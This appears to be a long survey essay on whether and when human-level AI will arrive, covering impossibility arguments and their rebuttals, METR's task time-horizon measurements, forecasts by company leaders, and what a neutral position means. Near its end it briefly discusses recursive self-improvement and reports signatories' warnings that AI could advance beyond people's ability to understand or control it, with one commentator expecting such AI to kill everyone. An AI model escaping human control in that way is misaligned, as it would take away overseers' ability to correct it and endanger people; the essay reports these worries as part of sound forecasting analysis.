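Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind, and think that no adequate source of training data for language could exist. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. They also grant that adequate training data could exist, but claim to prove that nobody could find such a program in a realistic amount of time by learning from human behaviour.

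They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can keep drawing examples of a situation s paired with something that a person might do in it. The data contain no errors and no bias, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

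B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, the program has to do only slightly better than 5%. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². Dr. Ingenia needs only a small but non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

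The theorem is that this problem is intractable, which means that the time and data needed to solve it grow astronomically as n increases. (Strictly, the result is that the problem is NP-hard. Almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it.) The proof relies on a different problem, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In Hirahara's problem there is a supply of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. The proof then goes like this:

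1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
2. Give it Hirahara's labelled inputs in place of human behaviour, and let it produce a program.
3. Test that program on fresh inputs. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method.

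van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that talk of inevitable AGI is false.

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Hirahara's inputs can follow almost any pattern, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and sentences mostly obey grammar. A method could therefore work well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's inputs without contradiction. The proof establishes only that no method can quickly learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

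Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks computers can already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. The proof would even imply that nobody can teach a computer to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely, show that this behaviour in particular is too hard to learn, and account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning system to favour some patterns over others. A system with the right bias can quickly learn what a blind search would take impractically long to find. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned. That seems right, and it is enough to defeat the theorem as an argument against human-level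 AI.

Children also pose a difficulty for this argument, because they learn to behave like people from a tiny sample of human behaviour. If thinking is computation, then at least one tractable learner already exists. The best reply is probably that evolution took an immense amount of time to find the starting point from which children learn, and that engineers may never find an equivalent. That could be true, but the theorem doesn't measure how hard finding one would be.

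The theorem is also about imitating humans, while most survey definitions of human-level AI are about doing tasks well. A system can do a task well without imitating people. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but it improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, even as its play became less like a person's.

Van Rooij and Guest have not softened their view. In a 2026 paper, they warn psychologists against using AI models as stand-ins for people. In a Radboud University press release, they add that research based on such models "will never be an adequate substitute for understanding and replicating human thought". This is mostly a claim about how to do psychology, and someone could accept it and still expect machines to take over most jobs.

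### Is "general intelligence" a coherent goal?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general". He says that human intelligence is specialised, and that people overlook this because they rarely notice the tasks they can't do. Van Rooij and colleagues are also critical of AGI, but they consider human intelligence general. A person can play chess, work out why her opponent has left the room in anger, and later use the incident in a novel. They consider this generality a key property of the human mind and the main reason the mind is so hard to reproduce.

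*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) puts the objection in mathematical form, using no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of three. Two rules fit those labels, one giving the fourth input a 0 and the other a 1. If both rules are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time, so no learner is better than any other. The same holds for any number of inputs, averaged over all possible rules. A learner can do well only on a restricted range of problems that happens to suit its bias, so there is no such thing as learning in general.

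The mathematics is correct, but human-level AI doesn't require learning in general, and people would fail on most of those rules too. A machine that could learn every human occupation would satisfy even the strictest survey definition, even if it did badly on random labels. According to the paper itself, the problem is well defined once somebody fixes the range of tasks. So the objection counts against some of the grander uses of the word "general", but not against "human-level".

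A less formal version of this argument is that intelligence is a messy collection of tricks for particular tasks, so there is no single definition to find and program. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a machine that had mastered all of our tricks would still be dangerous. It would also be human-level, even if no one could define its intelligence.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued on more practical grounds in 2025 that the field should stop treating AGI as its "north-star goal", partly because the word creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things. They would prefer more specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them. The word does cause confusion, as the example of the desk-only system showed, but it can be defined precisely. Full automation of labour, for instance, is clear enough to check one occupation at a time. The rest of their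 case is an objection to pursuing AGI and has no bearing on whether or when such a machine will exist.

### "Never" and "not by this method"

Many of the best-known critics of current AI think that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not reach human level by themselves, but they do not reject human-level AI in principle.

LeCun, the clearest case, dislikes the term AGI and considers language models a dead end, but he expects machines to eventually surpass people in everything people can do. He left Meta to start a company that works on "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in their surroundings. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote, would replace AGI with a superhuman goal, as its title suggests. His expectations are closer to an enthusiast's, although someone who heard only his remarks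 about chatbots could easily count him as an antagonist.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable on cases unlike those they learned from. He thinks AI also needs explicit reasoning with symbols, which makes his position nearly the opposite of Dreyfus's. He doesn't think human-level AI is impossible.

*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) states the weaker position. It assumes that people have general intelligence and that other instances of it, including artificial ones, are possible in principle. It argues that the field lacks a theory and that more data can't make up for that.

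Some researchers don't separate the claim that current neural networks can't reach human-level AI from the claim that no program can. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, concludes that AGI can't emerge from current neural networks at any scale, based on the Chinese room and Gödel's theorem, among other things. But Searle's Chinese room argument and Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem apply to every possible program. If they work, switching to a different kind of program won't help, and if they don't, they are no evidence against neural networks.

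The problem with the weaker claim is that "this method" keeps changing. Developers now combine language models with search, external tools and programs that check proofs. If such a combination reached human level, Marcus could say that it took more than a language model, his opponents could say that the language model provided most of the ability, and both might be right. Survey questions about "current approaches" are ambiguous in the same way. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough, but that doesn't mean they think AI will never reach human level.

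### What a machine could do to refute these arguments

Some of these arguments imply that machines will fail at something specific, and others would survive any performance whatsoever.

| Argument | Performance that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Tacit skill (Dreyfus) | Expert skill that nobody could write down as rules |
| Computers are not in the world (Fjelland) | Good answers to causal questions; passing the Turing test |
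| Chinese room (Searle) | None |
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | None in ordinary work |
| Complex systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | Mastery of language; the cognitive abilities of a crow |
| Intractable learning (van Rooij and colleagues) | Human-like behaviour in rigorous tests on complex situations |
| Incoherent goal (LeCun, Blili-Hamelin) | None |
| Not by this method (Marcus, LeCun) | Human-level AI built by this method |

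Dreyfus's forecasting record is better than his argument that human-level AI is impossible. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus ridiculed such forecasts, and it took forty years, although he also mocked the chess programs of the day and then lost to one. His reasons for thinking that human-level AI would never arrive were also reasons to think it wouldn't arrive soon, and the programs of his time did turn out to be the wrong kind. An antagonist can therefore be right about the next few decades for reasons that don't rule out human-level AI later.

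Fjelland asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual contest based on the Turing test five times, whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. Mitsuku called the question dumb but couldn't explain why, though any child could. He took this as a sign that computers lack understanding because they are not in the world, and argued that they could pass neither the full Turing test nor a smaller one about causes. Since then, chatbots have passed five-minute versions of the Turing test, and current language models explain the handshake question easily, all without bodies or childhoods. One can still argue that they merely borrow their understanding from human writers, but then performance in conversation was the wrong thing to test.

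Landgrebe and Smith made a riskier claim in a book first published in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. According to Rapaport, they call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They can argue that fluency is not mastery, but they would then need to say what a machine must do to show mastery. Their other prediction is holding up better. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) reports them as saying that nobody could engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. Language models solve problems that no crow could attempt, but no robot can yet find its own food in a city, avoid predators and raise young. It is unclear how much of that counts as cognition, and there is no agreed test.

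Language models already seem to clear the bar set by the intractability theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, who say that existing systems fail to meet it. Choosing the next word of a text is a human behaviour, the situation is everything written so far, and language models choose words that people would plausibly use far more often than chance, even after many pages. The researchers write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, so they could put any success down to a weak test, but the theorem's own bar is very low. They could also answer that written text is only a small part of what people do, but they claim that the result covers language taken separately.

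## Why do others expect human-level AI, and expect it soon?

Enthusiasts argue that human-level AI is possible because brains, which are made of ordinary matter, already do what the machine would have to do. They think it is near because measured trends will soon reach human level if they continue, and because AI is starting to speed up AI research. Someone can accept the argument that it is possible without accepting either argument that it is near, as the neuroscientist in the earlier example does.

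### Brains as proof of possibility

The argument for possibility is short:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. Human intelligence is the work of the brain.
3. Whatever one physical system can do, people could build another to do.
4. So people could build a machine with human-level intelligence.

A dualist, who thinks the mind is partly non-physical, can accept the first premise but rejects the second, because on this view the brain is only part of the mind. But surveys define human-level AI by performance. If the non-physical part makes no difference to what people do, a machine doesn't need it to perform as well as they do. If it does make a difference, it must be affecting neurons, and neuroscientists have found no sign of that.

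Dreyfus and Fjelland would object to the second premise too, because they think intelligence also requires a body, a childhood and a culture. As before, the reply is that a robot might have all three.

The third premise is the weakest. A star is also a physical system, and nobody can build one. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could model a brain well enough is an objection to this premise, as is the view that only evolution can produce intelligence. The usual reply is that evolution produced intelligence without any theory of how it works, so a builder may not need a full theory either. This reply makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it.

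Even if all three premises hold, the machine might have to be made of something like living tissue. To conclude that a digital computer could reach human-level intelligence, we must also assume that a program can reproduce what the brain does. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the founders of the field called this a conjecture in their Dartmouth proposal and then treated it as true. She is right that they didn't support it. Programs have since learned to do things that people once thought needed a mind, which supports the assumption, but only for the abilities that programs have matched so far.

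Fisher and Severini raise the frame problem as a possible gap. An intelligent system has to pick out the few facts that matter in a situation without checking an endless list of rules about relevance. This was a severe problem for rule-based programs. Language models can mostly pick out the relevant facts without such rules, though they still sometimes miss what matters.

The argument also says nothing about dates. It would have been exactly as good in 1956.

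### Kurzweil, Modis and the shape of the curve

Enthusiasts predict when human-level AI will arrive by extrapolating, as people did long before computers. Fisher and Severini write that the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, and inferred a general law of acceleration. He later applied this law to thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

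Kurzweil's version is more careful. He accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. But before it does, he argues, another takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Each new curve is steeper than the last, and together they add up to exponential growth. Modis thinks this growth is only the early part of one large S-curve. Kurzweil answered that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

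The data can't easily settle this. A standard S-curve with ceiling L and midpoint t₀ is

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential curve L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The two differ by about 1% when growth has reached 1% of the ceiling, and by about 10% when it has reached 10%. Real measurements are usually noisier than that, so either curve can fit the early data, and tiny changes in that data will greatly change the estimated ceiling.

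Modis's argument that competition limits growth holds for the share of people who use the internet, which can't exceed 100%, but nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for technology as a whole.

The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis matters less for human-level AI than it seems to. Progress in AI will surely level off at some point, but the position of that point relative to human level is what matters. If progress levels off well above human level, Kurzweil's curve and Modis's reach human level at nearly the same time.

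### The length of tasks AI can complete

The present form of the argument uses narrower trends. One is that language models' errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as compute, the amount of calculation used in training, grows. A developer can therefore roughly forecast a bigger model's errors before building it, but nobody can tell from those errors which jobs the model will be able to do. Another trend is in scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. A benchmark can no longer measure much progress once models approach full marks, and a score of 90% on a test of school mathematics is weak evidence of how close a system is to doing a job.

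METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offered a more natural unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers paid skilled professionals to do software tasks and timed them. They then gave AI agents the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, and β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

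The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a METR researcher.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
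| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought that guess was much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough for the models.

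The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. METR estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2027 at the fastest rate, in autumn 2028 at the middle rate, and in early 2030 at the slowest. These dates are rough because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans more than three and a half doublings.

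Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. In the original paper, horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter. If the formula above held up to 99% reliability, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would reach that level only on tasks of about three minutes. METR hasn't measured this, but expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If so, the 99% horizon would lag the 50% horizon by 7.7 doublings, or just under three years at the middle rate. Anyone who rejects the extrapolation because of reliability needs a reason to think that horizons at high reliability won't keep growing at a similar rate.

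Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is sturdier than the individual numbers:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took account of uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. One possible bias remains untested, that the hardest tasks may have gone to the best people.
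- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 probably came from crossing this easy stretch, though that can't explain the growth since.

METR's human times for the long tasks are also mostly guesses. In the January update, people had done only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

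### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly involve software, and have answers a computer can check. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project, and says an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs.

By late 2026, models were doing very well on tasks with checkable answers, and METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on them from an earlier model, Fable 5.1. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgment. When METR asked models to design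 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from workplaces are mixed too. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest overall benchmark scores.

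The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation for September 2026 gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes, and that the gap between the two is growing.

This is a good reason not to read METR's horizon as a forecast for office work. But someone reconstructed the 26.7 hours from benchmark scores. At the usual five-to-one ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, it implies a 50% horizon of over 130 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR was willing to vouch for. Real tasks may also fail for reasons unrelated to ability. If one request in five rests on a mistake or needs access that the agent lacks, even an agent that handled every other request perfectly would only just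 reach 80%.

These results impress enthusiasts because systems that could manage only a few minutes of programming in 2023 now finish half of the jobs that take a researcher an afternoon. Doubters note that the systems still can't replace one employee. Both groups are right about the results, but they disagree about whether progress on tasks that are easy to check will carry over to other tasks. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, and hard when the task is to choose a research direction whose value will be clear only in two years. The economist Acemoglu has argued that where nobody can specify a good outcome, AI mostly learns by copying people, and so won't do better than they do. If he is right, test results will keep improving, but AI will never be able to take over large parts of human work.

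### AI that speeds up AI research

The last argument is that human-level AI could arrive sooner than any of these dates. If AI does some of the work of AI research, better AI speeds up the research, which leads to still better AI. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

A feedback loop doesn't have to keep accelerating. Suppose one step of progress takes a company 12 months, and each step doubles the speed of its research.

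- If every step is equally hard, the steps take 12, 6 and 3 months, and so on. However many there are, they are all over within 24 months.
- If each step is twice as hard as the last, the two effects cancel and every step takes 12 months.
- If each step is three times as hard, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does more of the work.

Whether human-level AI arrives soon depends on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. The estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years shows that ideas are getting harder to find, but it is based on research done at human speed.

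Bottlenecks are a separate objection. If AI does a share p of the work k times faster and the rest goes on as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If three quarters of the work goes ten times faster, the whole goes about three times faster. Even if that three quarters took no time, the whole would go at most four times faster. Experiments need computers and time to run, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mentions many potential bottlenecks and adds that people still set the company's research priorities and judge the results.

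The best evidence so far comes from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up on an index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and fell to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so without AI's help Anthropic would presumably have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

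That is evidence that the loop has started, but it can't show whether the loop will run away. A better test would be whether the next doubling in speed comes sooner than this one did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to check. He quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

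Full automation of AI research would still not be human-level AI by most definitions, since a system could do that research very well and still be bad at other jobs, such as nursing. Enthusiasts expect AI to gain the remaining abilities quickly, because it would also do the research on robotics. This is plausible, but robots have to be built and tested in the physical world, where the bottlenecks are probably worse than in AI research.

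### Expecting it without welcoming it

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they warn of a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

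Many of them are enthusiasts in the sense used here. Shengjia Zhao of Meta writes that the companies are very close to AI that can beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that he expects unprecedented risks. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and wants everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, who isn't among the signatories listed on the statement's front page, thinks that self-improving AI could arrive in 2027 and would likely kill everyone.

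The statement begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, and it calls for the ability to arrange a pause, not for a pause itself. Signing it doesn't commit anyone to a date for human-level AI. Laura Weidinger of Google begins her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", which a neutral expert could have written. So the number of signatures shows that worry is common inside the companies, but not how many people expect human-level AI soon.

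### Forecasts from people with something to sell

The heads of AI companies tend to give the earliest dates. According to 80,000 Hours, at the start of 2025 they expected AGI within two to five years. They have an obvious reason to sound confident, since the prospect of AGI attracts investors. Some of their claims are also too vague to test. In July 2026 Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A researcher rejects this claim in *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026).

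Gebru and Bender (2026) go further in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a Japanese edition of their essay on AI hype. They argue that the year's celebrated hacking incidents resulted from poor security, that the mathematical results were less new than they looked, and that talk of "runaway" models shifts blame from companies to products. Their point about blame is a good one, but their point about mathematics is now weaker because the essay predates that autumn's results, which are much harder to dismiss.

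In the leaders' defence, they see new systems months before anyone else does, and 80,000 Hours thinks they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, if somewhat too optimistic. People with less to gain from hype, including METR's staff, have reached some of the same conclusions. The leaders also don't always say what would sell best. In September 2026, for example, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

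Brinsa also describes a case in which Anthropic claimed less in public than in private. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. A company trying to create hype would have made the stronger claim in public. But a doubling of the pace was a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to keep its figure below two.

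A forecaster's stake in a forecast is a reason to give their word less weight and look for independent evidence. The companies still hold much of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", but it relied on its own measurements. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders will learn more if someone else measures the result.

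## What does a neutral position amount to?

Someone can count as neutral on human-level AI for at least four different reasons:

- She doesn't know whether it is possible.
- She thinks it is possible but has no view on when.
- She has a forecast, but it gives weight to both early and late dates.
- She has no interest in it as a research goal.

These attitudes are easy to confuse because they all sound non-committal, but they lead to different answers in surveys.

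### Unsure whether it is possible

Fisher and Severini are agnostic about whether AGI is possible, which they include among the questions that "may never be fully answerable". They think anyone who expects AGI has a great deal to prove, but they say they don't mean to discredit the idea. The philosopher Simon took a similar position when he rejected Landgrebe and Smith's argument that human-level AI is impossible but added that nobody had shown it to be possible either.

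Doubt about possibility makes a person's forecasts look late. The chance of arrival by year t is

P(arrival by t) = P(possible) × P(arrival by t, if possible)

Suppose an agnostic puts the chance that human-level AI is possible at 60%, and agrees about the engineering with an enthusiast who is certain it is possible. Her estimate of the chance that it will exist by a given year is then 60% of the enthusiast's, so hers reaches 50% only when the enthusiast's reaches 83%. She has no 90% date, because her estimate can't rise above 60%. In the 2012 survey, some people ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI but not for a 50% chance. Some of them may have been agnostics of this kind, or they may have doubted that anyone would ever build it.

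### Possible, but with no date

Müller and Bostrom end their paper by restating their conclusion without dates. They see no strong reason to expect AI to stop advancing, although they allow that further progress may take "deep new insights". Anyone who thinks such insights are missing has a good reason not to name a year, because nobody can predict when they will come.

Many of the people who answered their questionnaire may have been in that position. About a third of them included "currently completely unknown" methods among those that might contribute most to HLMI. But when respondents were then asked for years, they could tick a box for "never" but not one for "don't know", so anyone with no view on the date had to invent one or leave a blank.

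### A spread-out forecast

The median answers in 2012 were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A person with exactly those beliefs would give 40% to the years from 2022 to 2040, another 40% to the years from 2040 to 2075, and 10% to everything later, including never. (These are medians of three separate sets of answers, so possibly nobody held this combination.)

This person is very uncertain about when HLMI will arrive, but she is an enthusiast rather than neutral because she is 90% confident that it will arrive by 2075. A spread-out forecast is neutral only if it gives substantial probability to HLMI arriving very late or never. To identify neutral forecasts, a survey has to measure each person's uncertainty, as the expert panel LEAP does, and not only the differences between people.

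### No interest in it as a goal

Müller and Bostrom wrote that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most AI research, which dealt with specific scientific and engineering problems. This was their impression of the field, not something they measured.

Others have described the same researchers as less neutral. According to Fisher and Severini, Ben Goertzel, a leading figure in the AGI community, wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were "deeply skeptical" of optimism like Kurzweil's. Both descriptions could be right, because a person's research topic doesn't reveal her opinion of human-level AI. Someone who works on speech recognition may think human-level AI is ten years away, or that it is impossible, or that it is irrelevant to her work.

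Indifference is probably less common now. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AGI as the explicit goal of companies like OpenAI and of much of the research community. Responses to the 2025 AAAI survey's question on research priorities are a better guide than anyone's impression.

### A hard case: AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are hard to place. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades, because products, habits, organisations and laws have to change before a new ability has much effect.

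In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) illustrates this with factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, which didn't work. The gains came about 40 years later, once they had rearranged their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained people. He thinks this reorganization has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering. One obstacle is reliability. His team found that over about two years, AI agents became far more accurate on benchmarks but only five or ten percentage points more reliable.

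Narayanan and Kapoor deny that human-level AI is a decisive threshold. The first nuclear weapon was a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once, but they argue that AGI would be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. In their view, if a company announced it tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans. A laboratory test also couldn't show that a system outperforms people at most jobs. For example, a system can't replace a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run experiments on patients. Survey designers try to avoid this problem by asking what would be feasible, but Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can know what is feasible in real workplaces until people have tried it.

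*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) declines to forecast very far ahead. It reports that people who expect superintelligence soon keep asking for a description of 2035 or 2045, and replies that such scenarios make sense only within those people's worldview. It says "We do not know" about what comes after the period it covers.

This sounds neutral, and they suggest that their position may already be the middle ground, but some of their other claims are not neutral. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

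In his 2026 talk, Narayanan separates four things that people often conflate: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks none of them implies any of the others. He believes humanlike AI is still a very long way off, partly because AI lacks human creativity, though he calls his reasons hypotheses. But he thinks today's models could transform the economy after a couple of decades of adaptation, and he agrees that in this sense AGI is already here.

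The schemes described earlier therefore give conflicting results.

| Scheme | Where Narayanan and Kapoor could go |
|---|---|
| Antagonistic, neutral, enthusiastic | Antagonistic, because they don't think AGI should guide plans; neutral, because they give no date; or enthusiastic, because Narayanan says one kind of AGI is here |
| Fisher and Severini | Strong skeptics, because they decline long-range forecasts; or weak transformationalists, because they expect an industrial revolution |
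| Floridi | Neither church; they reject superintelligence, but not on the grounds that computers only manipulate symbols |
| Tegmark | Probably techno-skeptics, though they never say "hundreds of years" |

Commentators disagree about them too. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats them as one side of a two-sided argument with people who expect superintelligence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress to AGI, or something very like it, within a few decades. The post argues that "normal" is the wrong word if that interpretation is right, though its author worries about having misunderstood.

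A neutral position on human-level AI can still be a definite view. Narayanan and Kapoor are neutral about when it will arrive, but they deny that it is important. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, rejects the question in a different way. She wants people to stop saying "AGI" and name a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research.

### Belief in private, caution in public

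A researcher may also have an opinion and think it would be wrong to present it as science. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court. A judge excludes rumours about where the defendant was, even though a rational person would give them some weight. Science likewise has strict rules about what counts as evidence, such as peer review and reproducibility, because researchers have biases and nobody can check their virtue. These rules are meant to establish facts that people will accept whatever they believed beforehand.

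Suppose one researcher starts with a 10% belief in some claim and another with 60%. Weak evidence, twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, moves them to 18% and 75%, so they still disagree. Strong evidence, a hundred times as likely if the claim is true, would instead move them to 92% and 99%. A scientist who speaks publicly only about strong evidence would say nothing in the first case, even though her own opinion had changed.

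Waiting for scientific consensus can delay action. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before Cotra thinks there was anything like a consensus. She calls the arguments about superintelligence speculative too, but doesn't mean it as an insult. She sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, although she strongly disagrees with them about the risk itself. She expects governments would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well if they relaxed their standards of evidence.

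But she also thinks these standards have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than careful studies can follow. In 2025, a randomised trial by METR suggested that AI tools from early that year slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their normal work without AI.

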